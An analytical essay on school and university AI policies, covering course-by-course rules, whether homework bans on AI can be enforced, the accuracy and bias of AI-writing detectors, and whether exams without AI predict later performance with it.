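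| Introduction to AI | Required, except that students must write their own reflections |

Beginners are not allowed to use AI because the course teaches them to write their first loops by hand. By the time they reach data structures, they can write basic code, so AI can help with larger projects while exams check that they still understand the material. The rule then tightens somewhat for the systems course, where students again learn by working through the problems. A rule based only on the year of study would not allow for this change. Chung similarly intends open AI use with quizzes for students who have passed introductory programming.

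No study has compared a sequence like this with a single rule for the whole degree. The sequence fits the evidence that people learn less when AI does the part they are supposed to be practising, but it is weakest in the first course. Beginners learn slowly, so a chatbot's work easily beats their own. If a beginner in the simplified model had an *m* of only 0.8, and homework counted for more than the test, her own homework would reach a quality of 1.92, but she would delegate to any AI whose work reached 1.28. So the students who would lose the most by delegating are also the most tempted to do it, and a teacher who bars AI from their homework has good reason to add a short weekly quiz on paper.

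## Whether a homework ban can be enforced

A teacher who bans beginners from using AI on their homework can't see whether they comply. The ban's value depends on how many students it stops, whether the school can show who broke it, and how much enforcing it burdens the students who followed it.

### How far a ban lowers AI use

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from asking students what they would do. For *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes asked 634 Middlebury students how likely they would be to use AI under four different rules:

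| Rule | Likely or extremely likely to use AI |
|---|---|
| Free use | 52.5% |
| No explicit policy | 42.2% |
| Use allowed with citation | 40.9% |
| Ban | 13.3% |

The share was 39.2 percentage points lower under a ban than under free use. Men were substantially more likely than women to say they would use AI despite a ban, and humanities students were the least likely.

These answers probably overstate the effect, because each student rated all four rules in the same question, which may have encouraged them to give each rule a different answer. A Norwegian study by Carvajal and colleagues avoided this by showing each student only one rule, chosen at random. A ban still lowered intended use, by 20.7 points among men and 37.2 among women. But both surveys measured intentions, and students filling in a questionnaire aren't facing a deadline and may not want to admit that they plan to cheat.

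The Middlebury question also covered any use of AI, so it doesn't show which uses students would give up. If a ban mainly deters careful students who would have asked AI for explanations, it could reduce AI use a lot but do little to protect learning.

Many applicants to an American master's programme in public policy appear to have broken a ban on generative AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to the programme in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Each applicant sent five essays. Detection software classed at least one as mainly AI-written for 22% of applicants in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. In 2025, it flagged 29% of all essays.

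Compliance could be higher or lower for homework, because the admissions office didn't screen essays for AI and an application matters more than a weekly assignment. The study also can't show how many applicants would have used AI without the ban. It does show that a signed promise alone won't keep use low. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict warnings. In the pilot survey *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), more than a quarter of students admitted to AI plagiarism.

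### Courses with and without a ban

No study seems to measure how much AI students actually use on the same homework with and without a ban. The closest, *Allowing Generative AI in Class* (Rojas, Rong and Bloomfield, 2025), compares exam results from two sections of an economics course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Both sections met on the same days and had the same lectures, homework and exams. One section (29 students) could use AI if they disclosed it, and had half a lecture on using it well. The other (28 students) had a ban and half a lecture on studying without AI.

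The two sections did about equally well on both supervised midterms. After adjusting for students' earlier grades and backgrounds, the section allowed to use AI scored 1.6 points higher on the first and 2.0 points lower on the second. With so few students, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the ban could have helped or harmed learning by a moderate amount.

The ban may also have been weak. Homework scores were high in both sections, and Rojas and colleagues think students in both were probably using AI, but they didn't measure AI use on this course's homework in the banned section. The syllabus there forbade AI "as a substitute for your authentic intellectual and creative work", which a student could easily read as allowing hints. The researchers also chose which section got which rule instead of assigning it at random.

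*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) reports a similar result from a programming course that began to allow AI. Exam scores didn't differ significantly from those of two earlier semesters. But the course also introduced interviews about students' code and moved some teaching out of class, and either change could have offset any harm from AI.

The Middlebury trial found that students learned more when they could use AI, but proctors enforced the ban on the other group. The trial therefore compared AI with no AI, whereas a teacher who writes "no AI" on a take-home essay gets an unknown mixture of work done with and without it.

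### What a district can switch off

A district can block chatbots on its own laptops, network and accounts. Blocking generative AI altogether is much harder, because companies have built it into other software. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that Canva and PowerPoint use it to help with pictures and layouts, and that some translation and read-aloud tools depend on it. Google Search shows an AI summary by default, so a student who searches for why Britain abolished the slave trade may read an AI answer before she reaches a website. Los Angeles has a technical block, but for these summaries it relies on a rule telling students not to interact with them.

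Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Klein that when districts say they are "banning" generative AI, they probably mean turning off tools that would write an essay or solve a maths problem. He expects some cases where it is unclear whether a tool counts. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, calls it "a lazy argument" to say schools shouldn't try to restrict AI because it is in everything. She also thinks restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features.

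Clancy has a point, since an incomplete block can still be useful. A tool that suggests slide layouts won't write a history essay. The larger gap for homework is the student's own phone. Many educators told Axios that nothing can stop students from using ChatGPT on personal devices (*Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing*). The Pewaukee district in Wisconsin blocks AI on the devices it owns but has also taught students about chatbots since 2022.

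### What it means when software flags an essay

A school that can't prevent AI use at home can try to detect it afterwards. In a 2025 survey of American teachers of grades 6 to 12, 43% regularly used AI detectors (DeJager, 2026, *84% of students use AI for homework*). Detectors can produce *false positives*, where they label a student's own essay as AI-written, and *false negatives*, where they pass an AI-written essay as human.

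Suppose 1,000 students each submit an essay, AI wrote 300 of the essays, and a detector flags 1% of human essays and misses 5% of AI essays. It would flag 285 AI essays and 7 of the 700 that students wrote themselves, so 7 of the 292 flagged students (2.4%) would be innocent.

Those two error rates are the upper limits that Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found for the commercial detector GPTZero on medium and long texts. They tested four detectors on 1,992 human texts written before 2020 and on matching texts from four AI models. The table applies some of their results to the same 1,000 essays:

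| Detector | False positives | False negatives | Honest students flagged | AI essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, on news articles | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.6 | 299 | 0.2% |
| GPTZero, upper limits | 1% | 5% | 7 | 285 | 2.4% |
| RoBERTa (free, older), on news articles | 78% | 14% | 544 | 257 | 68% |

A teacher would do better to ignore RoBERTa's results. These figures also favour the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas set each detector's threshold to suit their own collection of texts, which contained no student essays.

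The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many students cheat, so a flag is weaker evidence in a class where almost everyone obeys the ban. If AI wrote only 30 of the 1,000 essays, the GPTZero figures would give 28.5 correct flags and 9.7 wrong ones, and about a quarter of the accused students would be innocent.

Small error rates also add up for each student. Someone who writes 40 essays during a degree, each with a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged as AI-written, has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. At 0.01% per essay, the chance is 0.4%.

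### How accurate detectors are now

The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that version 4.1 of Pangram caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. With a sample this size, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed varied strongly with the version of the AI model. A school's detector could therefore become less effective when students move to a new chatbot.

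A general chatbot can now detect AI-written text as well as specialised detectors. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, and it wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written texts. But a teacher who uses whichever chatbot is available could get much worse results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash misjudged about 14% of the fully human-written texts in a smaller sample.

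Students wrote many of the admissions essays before ChatGPT existed, so those essays are a useful check for false positives. GPTZero labeled 0.1% to 0.3% of them AI-written with high confidence, and Pangram flagged at most 0.1%. Including verdicts of "mixed" authorship raised Pangram's rate to between 1.4% and 2.8%. A school that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating would accuse many more innocent students.

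Isley and colleagues also removed headers, formatting marks and essay questions before running the software. This cleaning changed 865 verdicts, about 2.3% of all the essays, from AI to something else. A teacher who uploads a document without cleaning it may see higher rates of false flags than those published.

These studies cover prose, so they provide little evidence about algebra homework, where two students who both use the standard method will write almost the same lines. A detector also can't identify AI tutoring if the student asks for an explanation and then writes her own answer. A ban on all AI help therefore includes some uses that leave no trace in the homework.

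### Students writing in a second language

Early AI detectors were badly biased against people writing in a second language. In a 2023 study led by Weixin Liang, seven detectors wrongly flagged as AI-written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American 8th graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) also describes this study. Many early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary tend to write more predictably.

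Some detectors still have very high error rates on writing by non-native speakers. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic texts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The share of texts wrongly flagged ranged from almost none to all, depending on the detector. After professional editing, one detector's false-positive rate fell from 17% to 8% and another's rose from 25% to 32%, although the ideas and the author were the same.

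Isley and colleagues tested Pangram and GPTZero, which Park and colleagues did not, and found no sign of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, says the gap in its product exists only for texts under 300 words, which would still matter for short homework answers. The bias also depends on the language. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native speakers of Czech write less predictably than native speakers, the reverse of the pattern in English.

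The best commercial AI detectors are no longer biased against second-language writers, but many others still are. A school should find out which kind it has before it accuses anyone. Detectors may also be biased against autistic students, but so far the evidence is anecdotal.

### Rules that allow some help

A complete ban is easier to police than conditional permission, at least for essays. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had an AI improve the prose of abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the improved versions, and GPTZero flagged 38%. Under a complete ban those flags would be correct. If the rule lets students have AI polish their English, the same flags would fall on students who did nothing wrong. (The AI could rewrite freely, so corrections to grammar alone might produce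 fewer flags.)

Gehring and Paaßen (2025), in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education*, tested four research detectors on student essays. The detectors separated fully human essays from the rest fairly well. But when the researchers counted AI-polished student writing as allowed and limited false accusations to 5%, the detectors caught far fewer of the forbidden essays, and often almost none.

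Newer models may change this, because they can identify the source of the words and the source of the ideas separately. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the ideas in 97% of a sample of 860 documents, and in 99% of those where AI had written or polished a human's ideas. A teacher who lets students use AI to edit an essay but not to plan it could in principle use such a model to look for breaches. Nobody has tested this in a real course, where students revise for weeks and mix ideas from lectures, friends and chatbots.

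### From suspicion to proof

Even an accurate detector gives the teacher only a probability. When software finds plagiarism, the teacher can compare the essay with the copied source. An AI detector has no source to show, so neither the teacher nor the student can check its result. A chatbot used as a detector gives reasons and quotes sentences from the essay as evidence, but a human could have written those sentences too, and a fluent explanation may make a wrong result more convincing.

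Karr and colleagues recommend considering drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation before imposing any penalty. At 12 minutes each, conversations with all 292 students flagged in the earlier example would take about 58 hours, most of it spent with students who did use AI.

Teachers who rely on their own judgement instead will make more mistakes. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely each of 100 essays was to be written by AI. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would give the AI essay the higher rating about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

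They also gave suspected essays lower marks for quality. Each step up a six-point scale of suspicion lowered the mark by about 0.1 points out of 6, even after the researchers controlled for the essay's measured quality and whether software had classed it as AI-written. An honest applicant whose style looked like a chatbot's would also lose marks, without being accused or having a chance to respond. The effect is small and the estimate comes from very few raters, but any teacher who suspects an essay could do the same without noticing.

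Some honest students change how they work. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Axios that false accusations are a growing problem. A member of his family wrote assignments and then altered them for fear that the teacher's detector would flag them. Students with this fear can learn to make their writing worse on purpose.

### A rule that some students break

Supporters can still defend a ban that is hard to enforce, because people often follow poorly enforced rules. If the effect is even half as large as the Middlebury answers suggest, a clear ban would lower intended use by about 20 percentage points. But students have to know about the ban. At Middlebury, 19% found their courses' AI rules unclear, and most of the younger students in RAND's survey knew of no schoolwide rule.

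A teacher can also use a ban to explain what the work is for. In *AI is harmful for learning*, the teacher Ethan Hein says he bans AI more to help students learn than to protect academic integrity. When one student submitted a chatbot's answer to a discussion question, he explained the rule and let the student try again. He also used a detector, but a mistake would have meant only an evening's extra work for the student.

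Opponents reply that a ban only some students obey rewards dishonesty, and some students at Middlebury called bans unfair for this reason. Honest students lose most when a course limits the number of As. Even when the teacher grades against a fixed standard, an employer or graduate school may prefer classmates who cheated and got higher marks.

So far, the shift in marks seems to be small on average. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 138,386 students at an American university from 2016 to 2025 to test whether grades rose more after ChatGPT's release in courses that relied on take-home work. It found no consistent effect, and could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a 4-point scale. Two earlier studies, in Israel and Texas, did find rises, but most were too small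 for this study to rule out.

A small average rise in grades could include much larger rises for some students. If 30% of students delegated their work to AI and nobody else's grade changed, an average rise of 0.11 would mean about 0.37 points for each of them, slightly more than the step from a B to a B+. But Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that students' pre-university test scores predicted their grades in these courses about as well as before. The researchers didn't know which courses banned AI, and many instructors had moved weight back to supervised work after the pandemic, so the results don't show that an unenforced ban on heavily weighted homework is fair.

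### Bans on practice work and on evidence work

The reply about norms is strongest for ungraded practice work. Suppose a ban reduces the number of students who delegate a weekly problem set to AI from 50 in 100 to 30. Twenty more students get the practice, and the 30 who break the rule mainly harm themselves, because the work earns no marks. The teacher has little reason to run a detector or punish anyone, so honest students face almost no risk of being falsely accused. The main drawback is for students who obey the ban and get stuck.

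When homework is used as evidence of what students have learned, the same 70% obedience is far too low, because the school has to vouch for each student's mark and doesn't know which 30% are unearned. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) left ten classes out of its analysis of learning because students might have been able to use AI in the assessments. The study required procedures that the researchers could verify, so a written ban or an honour code wasn't enough. Supervision changes behaviour. On the ALEKS placement test, students sped up on word problems only when nobody was watching.

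Most homework counts for a small part of the final grade. If it counts for 5%, a ban with little enforcement is probably tolerable, since a student who gains 20 marks out of 100 on the homework by cheating adds only one mark to the course total. If it counts for 50%, the same student adds ten marks, minus any lost on the exam. A school that keeps take-home work at that weight needs some supervised check on it, because even with better detectors it would still have to decide individual cases on probabilities.

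## Whether tests without AI measure what students will need outside school

A student's mark in a supervised exam without AI may be a poor guide to how well she later works with it. Some opponents of bans therefore argue that keeping AI out of schoolwork makes sense only if the ability students show without tools carries over to places where they have tools. Researchers worked out most of this argument between 1987 and 1999, with calculators, notebooks and word processors in mind.

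### Thinking in school and outside it

Lauren Resnick, an education researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, gave the best-known version in 1987, in her presidential address to the American Educational Research Association, "Learning in School and Out". She opened with the popular belief, quoted by Wolk (2005), that there is "a practical intelligence, different from school intelligence" and that it matters more in real life. She then drew four contrasts, summarised here from a reader's notes on the address, *How School Learning Differs from Other Learning; Learning in school and out* (2010):

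| In school | Outside school |
|---|---|
| Students mostly work alone, and teachers judge them alone | People depend on each other, like a crew piloting a ship into harbour |
| Students think without tools | People think with calculators, tables and instruments |
| Students work with symbols | People often reason directly with objects, as dairy workers do when they put orders together |
| Teachers aim at general skills | People need skills specific to their situation |

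The second contrast matters most for AI. Schools most value what students can do without books, notes or calculators, although most mental work elsewhere relies on such tools. Resnick added that tools let people with little education take part in complicated work, and let highly educated people do far more than they could unaided.

She did not conclude that schools should simply train people for particular jobs and tools. In studies she cited, construction foremen struggled with scales they hadn't met before, and bookies struggled with bets that their printed tables didn't cover. Some people without schooling failed completely, while those with schooling did better, usually by making up new methods rather than using the ones school had taught them. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, add that Brazilian bookies handled routine bets in much the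 same way, whatever their schooling. They point out that the evidence is correlational, so the bookies who stayed longer at school may have been more adaptable to begin with.

If schooling did cause the difference, its value to a bookie depended on how often customers wanted a bet that wasn't in the table. Similarly, in a job where AI does the routine work, the value of unaided skill would depend on how often non-routine work comes up.

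### The student and her notebook

Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, asks what has learned something when a student keeps careful, well-organised notes on medieval history. Most theories of learning count only what is in her head, which Perkins calls the *person-solo*. He proposes considering the *person-plus*, the student together with the notebook and whatever else she thinks with. If she can find an idea quickly and use it, he argues, it doesn't matter much whether it is in her memory or her notebook. He accepts that a notebook isn't as good as memory for every purpose.

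An engineer designing a bridge uses tables of material strengths, building regulations, design software and help from her team. A pencil-and-paper test would leave out most of what she uses to design it. Perkins complains that schools let students study with textbooks and encyclopedias but judge them almost entirely on what they can do without these resources.

Perkins rejects the assumption that anyone who knows a subject will soon pick up the tools, which a defender of tests without AI might rely on, and calls it the *fingertip effect*. Students who got word processors used them mainly to fix spelling and tidy sentences, whereas experienced writers used them to reorganise whole texts. Anand and Idan's trial suggests that AI is similar, since the students who gained most from ChatGPT were those who wrote good requests and checked the answers, a skill that an exam without AI doesn't measure.

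Perkins still thinks people should carry in their heads what he calls higher-order knowledge, such as strategies for solving problems and a sense of what counts as a good explanation in a field. People need this knowledge from moment to moment and in many places, it changes slowly, and there isn't much of it. A formula the engineer checks once a month can stay in a book. He also accepts timed drill for children who are slow at basic arithmetic. So even someone who agrees with Perkins has reason to test some things without tools.

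### Performance with a tool and ability left behind by it

*Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991) distinguishes two ways a technology could make people more capable. *Effects with* a technology occur while someone is using it, and *effects of* a technology remain when they work without it. If someone does sums better while using an abacus, that is an effect with the abacus. If they later do sums better in their head because they have absorbed its procedures, that is an effect of the abacus. In the Turkish trial, the ordinary chatbot improved practice scores, which was an effect with the chatbot, but lowered exam scores, which was an effect of it.

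*Coparticipando en el conocimiento* (1992), the article's Spanish translation, describes two ways of judging ability that follow from the two effects. A *systemic* judgment is based on the quality of what the person and the machine produce together, and an *analytic* one on what the person contributes. The systemic view becomes a problem once the machine needs very little from its user. Salomon and colleagues imagine a diagnostic program so good that a new doctor only has to type in the data. The diagnosis may be excellent, but it is no evidence that the doctor knows any medicine. A teacher who marks take-home essays under an open-use policy has this problem now.

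Salomon and colleagues concluded in 1991 that schools should still care about performance without the technology, even if clever machines became as common as pencils. They argued that people would still have to work out what readers will think of an argument, or how to fit new ideas about the Soviet Union with their old ones. A student can now put both questions to a chatbot, so the case for unaided ability is narrower than the one they made. She still has to notice that her argument needs checking and judge whether the chatbot's reply is any good.

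### Tests of what students know and tests of how they learn

In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), Bransford and Schwartz criticise unaided tests for a different reason. Researchers usually test *transfer*, the use of earlier learning in a new situation, through what Bransford and Schwartz call *sequestered problem solving*. Like a jury kept away from the news, the student works without books, colleagues or feedback, and gets no second attempt. Bransford and Schwartz also want to measure *preparation for future learning*, which is how well someone learns new material when she has resources to learn from. They point out that employers don't expect new staff to know everything already, but want people who can learn from texts, computer programs and colleagues.

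The two kinds of test can rank students differently. In one experiment by Schwartz and colleagues, undergraduates studied theories of memory. One group received simplified data from classic experiments, such as the words people had recalled from a list, and had to find and graph the patterns. Another group read a chapter that described the same experiments and explained the results, then wrote a summary. When the researchers asked whether it was true that people tend to remember the first thing they read, the students who had written summaries did better.

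Both groups then heard the same lecture. Afterwards they had to predict the results of a memory experiment that was new to them, and this time the students who had worked with data did much better. A third group analysed the data twice but never heard the lecture, and did very poorly. Working with the data had prepared students to learn the theory from the lecture, but hadn't taught them the theory by itself.

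Students did this experiment's final prediction task without aid, so the result isn't evidence that exams should allow tools. It does suggest that a test given straight after a lesson can miss a benefit that appears once students have been able to learn more. This is a little uncertain, because the early question tested recall and the later task tested prediction, which could explain part of the reversal. Exploring first also isn't always better. TIE, a publication for international schools, describes a study in which students who read a worked solution did better on unfamiliar problems than students who first tried to invent their own.

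Another of Bransford and Schwartz's examples is closer to working with AI. Researchers asked fifth graders and college students for a plan to save the bald eagles in their state, and neither group produced one that would have worked. When asked what they would want to find out, the fifth graders wanted to know how big eagles are and what they eat. The college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what kinds of specialists a recovery plan would need. Someone with a library or a chatbot would probably get further with the college students' questions. But the researchers didn't let the students look anything up, so nobody knows whether the college students would have learned more.

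Cardoso-Silva (2026) applies this criticism to research on AI in *The Wrong Test*. He teaches data science at the London School of Economics and worries that his students submit code they don't understand. But he argues that trials in which students work with AI and then take an exam without it, like the Turkish one, can't show whether working with AI changed the questions students ask or how readily they learn the next topic. He is right that these exams don't measure those things, but the fact that they could have missed a benefit isn't evidence that there was one. Working with AI could equally have made students worse at learning the next topic.

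A test of future learning is also harder to design now than in 1999. Bransford and Schwartz were developing a computer program that asked students which of several pizzas was the best value for money. Students who got it wrong could choose how much help they wanted, from a dictionary definition to a simulation, and then try a similar problem. If the help includes a chatbot, a student can get the second problem right without learning any geometry. The examiner would have to withhold help on the second problem or grade how the student used the chatbot, and Cardoso-Silva expects such grading to take a lot of staff time.

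### Two students and two jobs

In the chain of inferences behind a mark, all of this concerns extrapolation to work outside the course. An invented example shows what that step depends on. Student A has an unaided skill of 80 and a skill in directing AI of 40, where directing means asking for the right things and checking what comes back. Student B has 50 and 80. Performance in the first job is 0.7 times unaided skill plus 0.2 times skill in directing AI. In the second job, the weights are the other way round. (They don't add up to 1 because other qualities matter too, and the example leaves those out.)

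| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | 80 | 50 |
| Skill in directing AI | 40 | 80 |
| Performance in the first job | 64 | 51 |
| Performance in the second job | 44 | 66 |

An employer who relies on an unaided exam will hire A for either job, which is right for the first but a bad mistake for the second. If the employer relies on a test of directing AI instead, B will get either job, and the mistake will be in the first. A is 30 points better than B at unaided work and 40 points worse at directing AI, so A does better on the job only if unaided skill matters at least a third more than skill in directing AI. Only measurement can show whether it does, and it probably has to be done job by job.

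The example also assumes that the student who is better at one skill is worse at the other. If the students who do well unaided are mostly the same ones who direct AI well, the choice of test matters much less. With weights *u* for unaided skill and *d* for directing AI, and a correlation of *r* between the two skills, the correlation between an unaided mark and performance at work is

(*u* + *dr*) / √(*u*² + *d*² + 2*udr*)

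This assumes that students vary equally on both skills, that the test measures unaided skill perfectly, and that nothing else affects performance. A value of 1 would mean that the unaided mark predicts performance perfectly.

| Correlation between the two skills | First job (0.7 unaided, 0.2 directing AI) | Second job (0.2 unaided, 0.7 directing AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
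| 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Even if a job mostly involves directing AI, an unaided exam can predict well who will succeed in it, provided that skill at working without AI is strongly correlated with skill at directing it (at 0.8, for example). If the two skills are unrelated, the exam is nearly useless for this prediction. Opponents of unaided exams therefore need to show that the skills are only weakly correlated, as well as that work now involves AI.

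Adding the two skills together may also be wrong. It implies that someone with no unaided skill and a score of 80 for directing AI would score 56 in the second job, well ahead of A. That is plausible if she can tell good answers from bad ones without knowing the subject. If she can't, her skill in directing AI is worth little by itself, and the formula underweights unaided skill.

### Unrealistic tests can still be useful

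A common reply is that school doesn't have to copy the conditions it prepares people for. Musicians practise scales they won't perform, and opticians test drivers' eyesight with a letter chart because people who can't read the letters will probably also miss road signs.

The eye chart and musical scales support different arguments. The eye chart is a useful test because its result predicts something about driving. An unaided exam could be useful in the same way, so critics need to show more than that the exam looks nothing like a modern office. But its defenders also need evidence that it predicts performance, and the exam's long use doesn't provide it, since AI may have changed how much each skill matters. Scales are a form of practice, and they can make someone a better musician even if a scales test would be a poor way to choose between two violinists for an orchestra.

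Schools also use marks to decide who is ready for the next course. An unaided algebra exam may predict marks in an unaided calculus exam very well. That helps schools place students, but using it to defend the whole system is circular, because each exam is justified only by how well it predicts the next. Education for Thinking quotes a passage from the journal *Educational Researcher* arguing that doing well at school tasks "should not be justified as a self-contained activity".

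Resnick also wanted schools to prepare people for civic and cultural life, not just work, and described school as a place for reflection and reasoning. A parent may want her daughter to follow a political argument or enjoy a novel even if no employer pays for it. For her, the case for banning AI in an English course doesn't depend on how much any job relies on unaided work. This is a good reason to reject the "only if" in the original argument, though it is less useful to a university whose degrees are supposed to show that graduates are ready for a profession.

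### Tools that change and places without them

A 14-year-old who learns to direct today's chatbots will use different ones at work. Bransford and Schwartz raised the same concern about word processors. They cite research in which teaching people how a program was organised took longer than drilling them in its commands, but helped them learn new programs faster. Suppose student B's skill in directing AI falls from 80 to 50 because B's habits are partly out of date, while student A's stays at 40. B's lead in the second job then falls from 22 points to 1.

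Changes in technology can make unaided skills obsolete too. Salomon and colleagues mention working out square roots by hand as a skill that people might lose to machines, and few would now want it back. Changing tools are therefore a reason to teach the skills that will last longest, with or without AI. Knowing how to check a source will probably stay useful longer than a trick for wording AI prompts, and a student could learn it either way.

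Some settings have no AI, or leave no time to use it. People have to answer questions in meetings, and Perkins points out that they also think while washing the dishes or talking a problem over with a friend. Suppose part of the second job is done without AI, and performance on that part equals unaided skill. A then overtakes B once that part makes up more than about 42% of the job. A smaller share could be enough if mistakes in that part are more serious. This objection is strong for jobs in which people must act at once, but it gets weaker as AI becomes available in more places.

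### Why the argument matters less for practice work

When homework is practice, nobody outside school needs to infer anything from the result. A ban on AI is then justified only if students who practise without it end up more capable than students who practise with it, including when they later use AI.

Suppose a term of homework without AI raises a student's unaided skill by 10 points and, because she now understands the AI's answers better, her skill in directing AI by 6. Her performance in the second job rises by 6.2 points (0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 6), mostly from the skill she didn't practise. A term of homework with AI might instead raise her unaided skill by 2 and her skill in directing AI by 8, for a gain of 6.0. The ban produces a slightly larger gain, even for a job that mostly involves directing AI. If homework without AI didn't also improve her skill in directing it, the ban would produce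 a gain of only 2 points, compared with 6 for homework with AI.

The case for banning AI in practice work is weaker if unaided skill matters little at work. A ban can still be justified, though, if practising without AI also helps students work with it later. Most trials that compare learning with and without AI end with an unaided test, so they can't show how large that benefit is.

Leaving AI out of a test is more of a problem when the mark serves as evidence for employers, because they see only the final mark and can't add back what the exam left out. A school could report two marks, one for supervised work without AI and one for supervised work with it. If student A scored 80 without AI and 40 with it, and student B scored 50 and 80, an employer could weight the marks to suit the job, and the school wouldn't have to guess the weights. But it is hard to design the second test so that its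 mark measures the student. If a chatbot alone would score 85 on the task, and everyone who uses it scores between 84 and 92, the mark will barely separate A from B. The examiner would need tasks on which the chatbot often makes mistakes.

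## Whether unaided skill still matters when AI can do the work

Calculators are the nearest precedent for AI in homework. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies of calculator use by school students. In most grades, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching did better on pencil-and-paper tests of basic skills than students who didn't. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine and ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back the average student.

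Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculator use. Students who had learned with calculators did better at both calculation and problem solving when they could also use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculators hadn't held back their skills overall.

A tool that replaces a skill therefore doesn't always weaken it. The poor Grade 4 result may be a warning, because American schools teach long multiplication and division at about that age, and a calculator does the calculations students should be practising. But third and fifth graders practise arithmetic too, and one poor result among so many grades could be chance.

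Calculators are a poor comparison for AI mainly because a calculator does only one step, the arithmetic. Suppose a shop cuts the price of a £60 coat by 15% and then by another 20%. A student with a calculator still has to realise that the second cut applies to the reduced price before she can work out 60 × 0.85 × 0.8 = £40.80. With a chatbot, she can photograph the question and copy the answer.

A calculator's answers are also much easier to check than a chatbot's. The calculator gives the right answer to whatever sum the student enters, so mistakes are usually the student's, and a rough estimate will catch many of them. A chatbot can misread the question, invent a fact or make a bad argument, and no single check finds all of these.

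### Who gains most from AI at work

Workplace studies give a better idea of how much a person's own knowledge adds when AI is available. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. According to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it on average. Novice and less skilled agents resolved 30% to 34% more, while the most experienced hardly changed. In this job, AI replaced much of what experience had provided. Novices may also have learned from the assistant, since agents who had used it kept some of their extra speed during outages.

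The experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, whose main result came up earlier, tested education instead of experience. Its 1,174 participants, all Argentine adults aged 25 to 45, had to answer an email from a fictional boss by working out what had gone wrong in a business and proposing a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The table shows average scores in standard deviations, counted from the less educated group without AI:

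| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Less education | 0 | 1.24 |
| More education | 0.55 | 1.38 |

On this task, AI raised scores more than twice as much as the extra education did. Less educated participants with AI easily outscored more educated participants without it. Among those with AI, the more educated still scored slightly higher, and they were more likely to write structured requests.

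Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI scored 0.17 SD higher than those who hadn't, so they had learned slightly more about the problem. They still scored 0.20 SD below the more educated participants who had used AI. The experiment took about 21 minutes, and the task supplied all the information participants needed, so knowing a subject in depth gave them little advantage.

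In other settings, AI helped stronger performers more. The same paper describes a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Revenue and profit didn't change significantly on average, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Roldán reports in *When generative AI increases inequality* that high-skilled students gained significantly more than their peers from using ChatGPT to prepare for one-on-one debates.

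A support agent can often send the suggested reply unchanged, but an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits her shop, and a debater has to answer an opponent who has read different material. Knowledge probably helps more in tasks that require such judgment than in tasks where the first answer is good enough, although nobody designed these experiments to test that.

All of these experiments study AI that helps a worker. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, warns that they provide less evidence about what happens when AI replaces the worker. If a company no longer needs support agents, it doesn't matter that AI had made the novices nearly as good as the veterans.

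### Who notices when the AI is wrong

Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. On tasks that suited AI, using it improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and of the stronger half by 17%. The researchers also chose a task that looked about as hard but that AI tended to get wrong. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it than those without.

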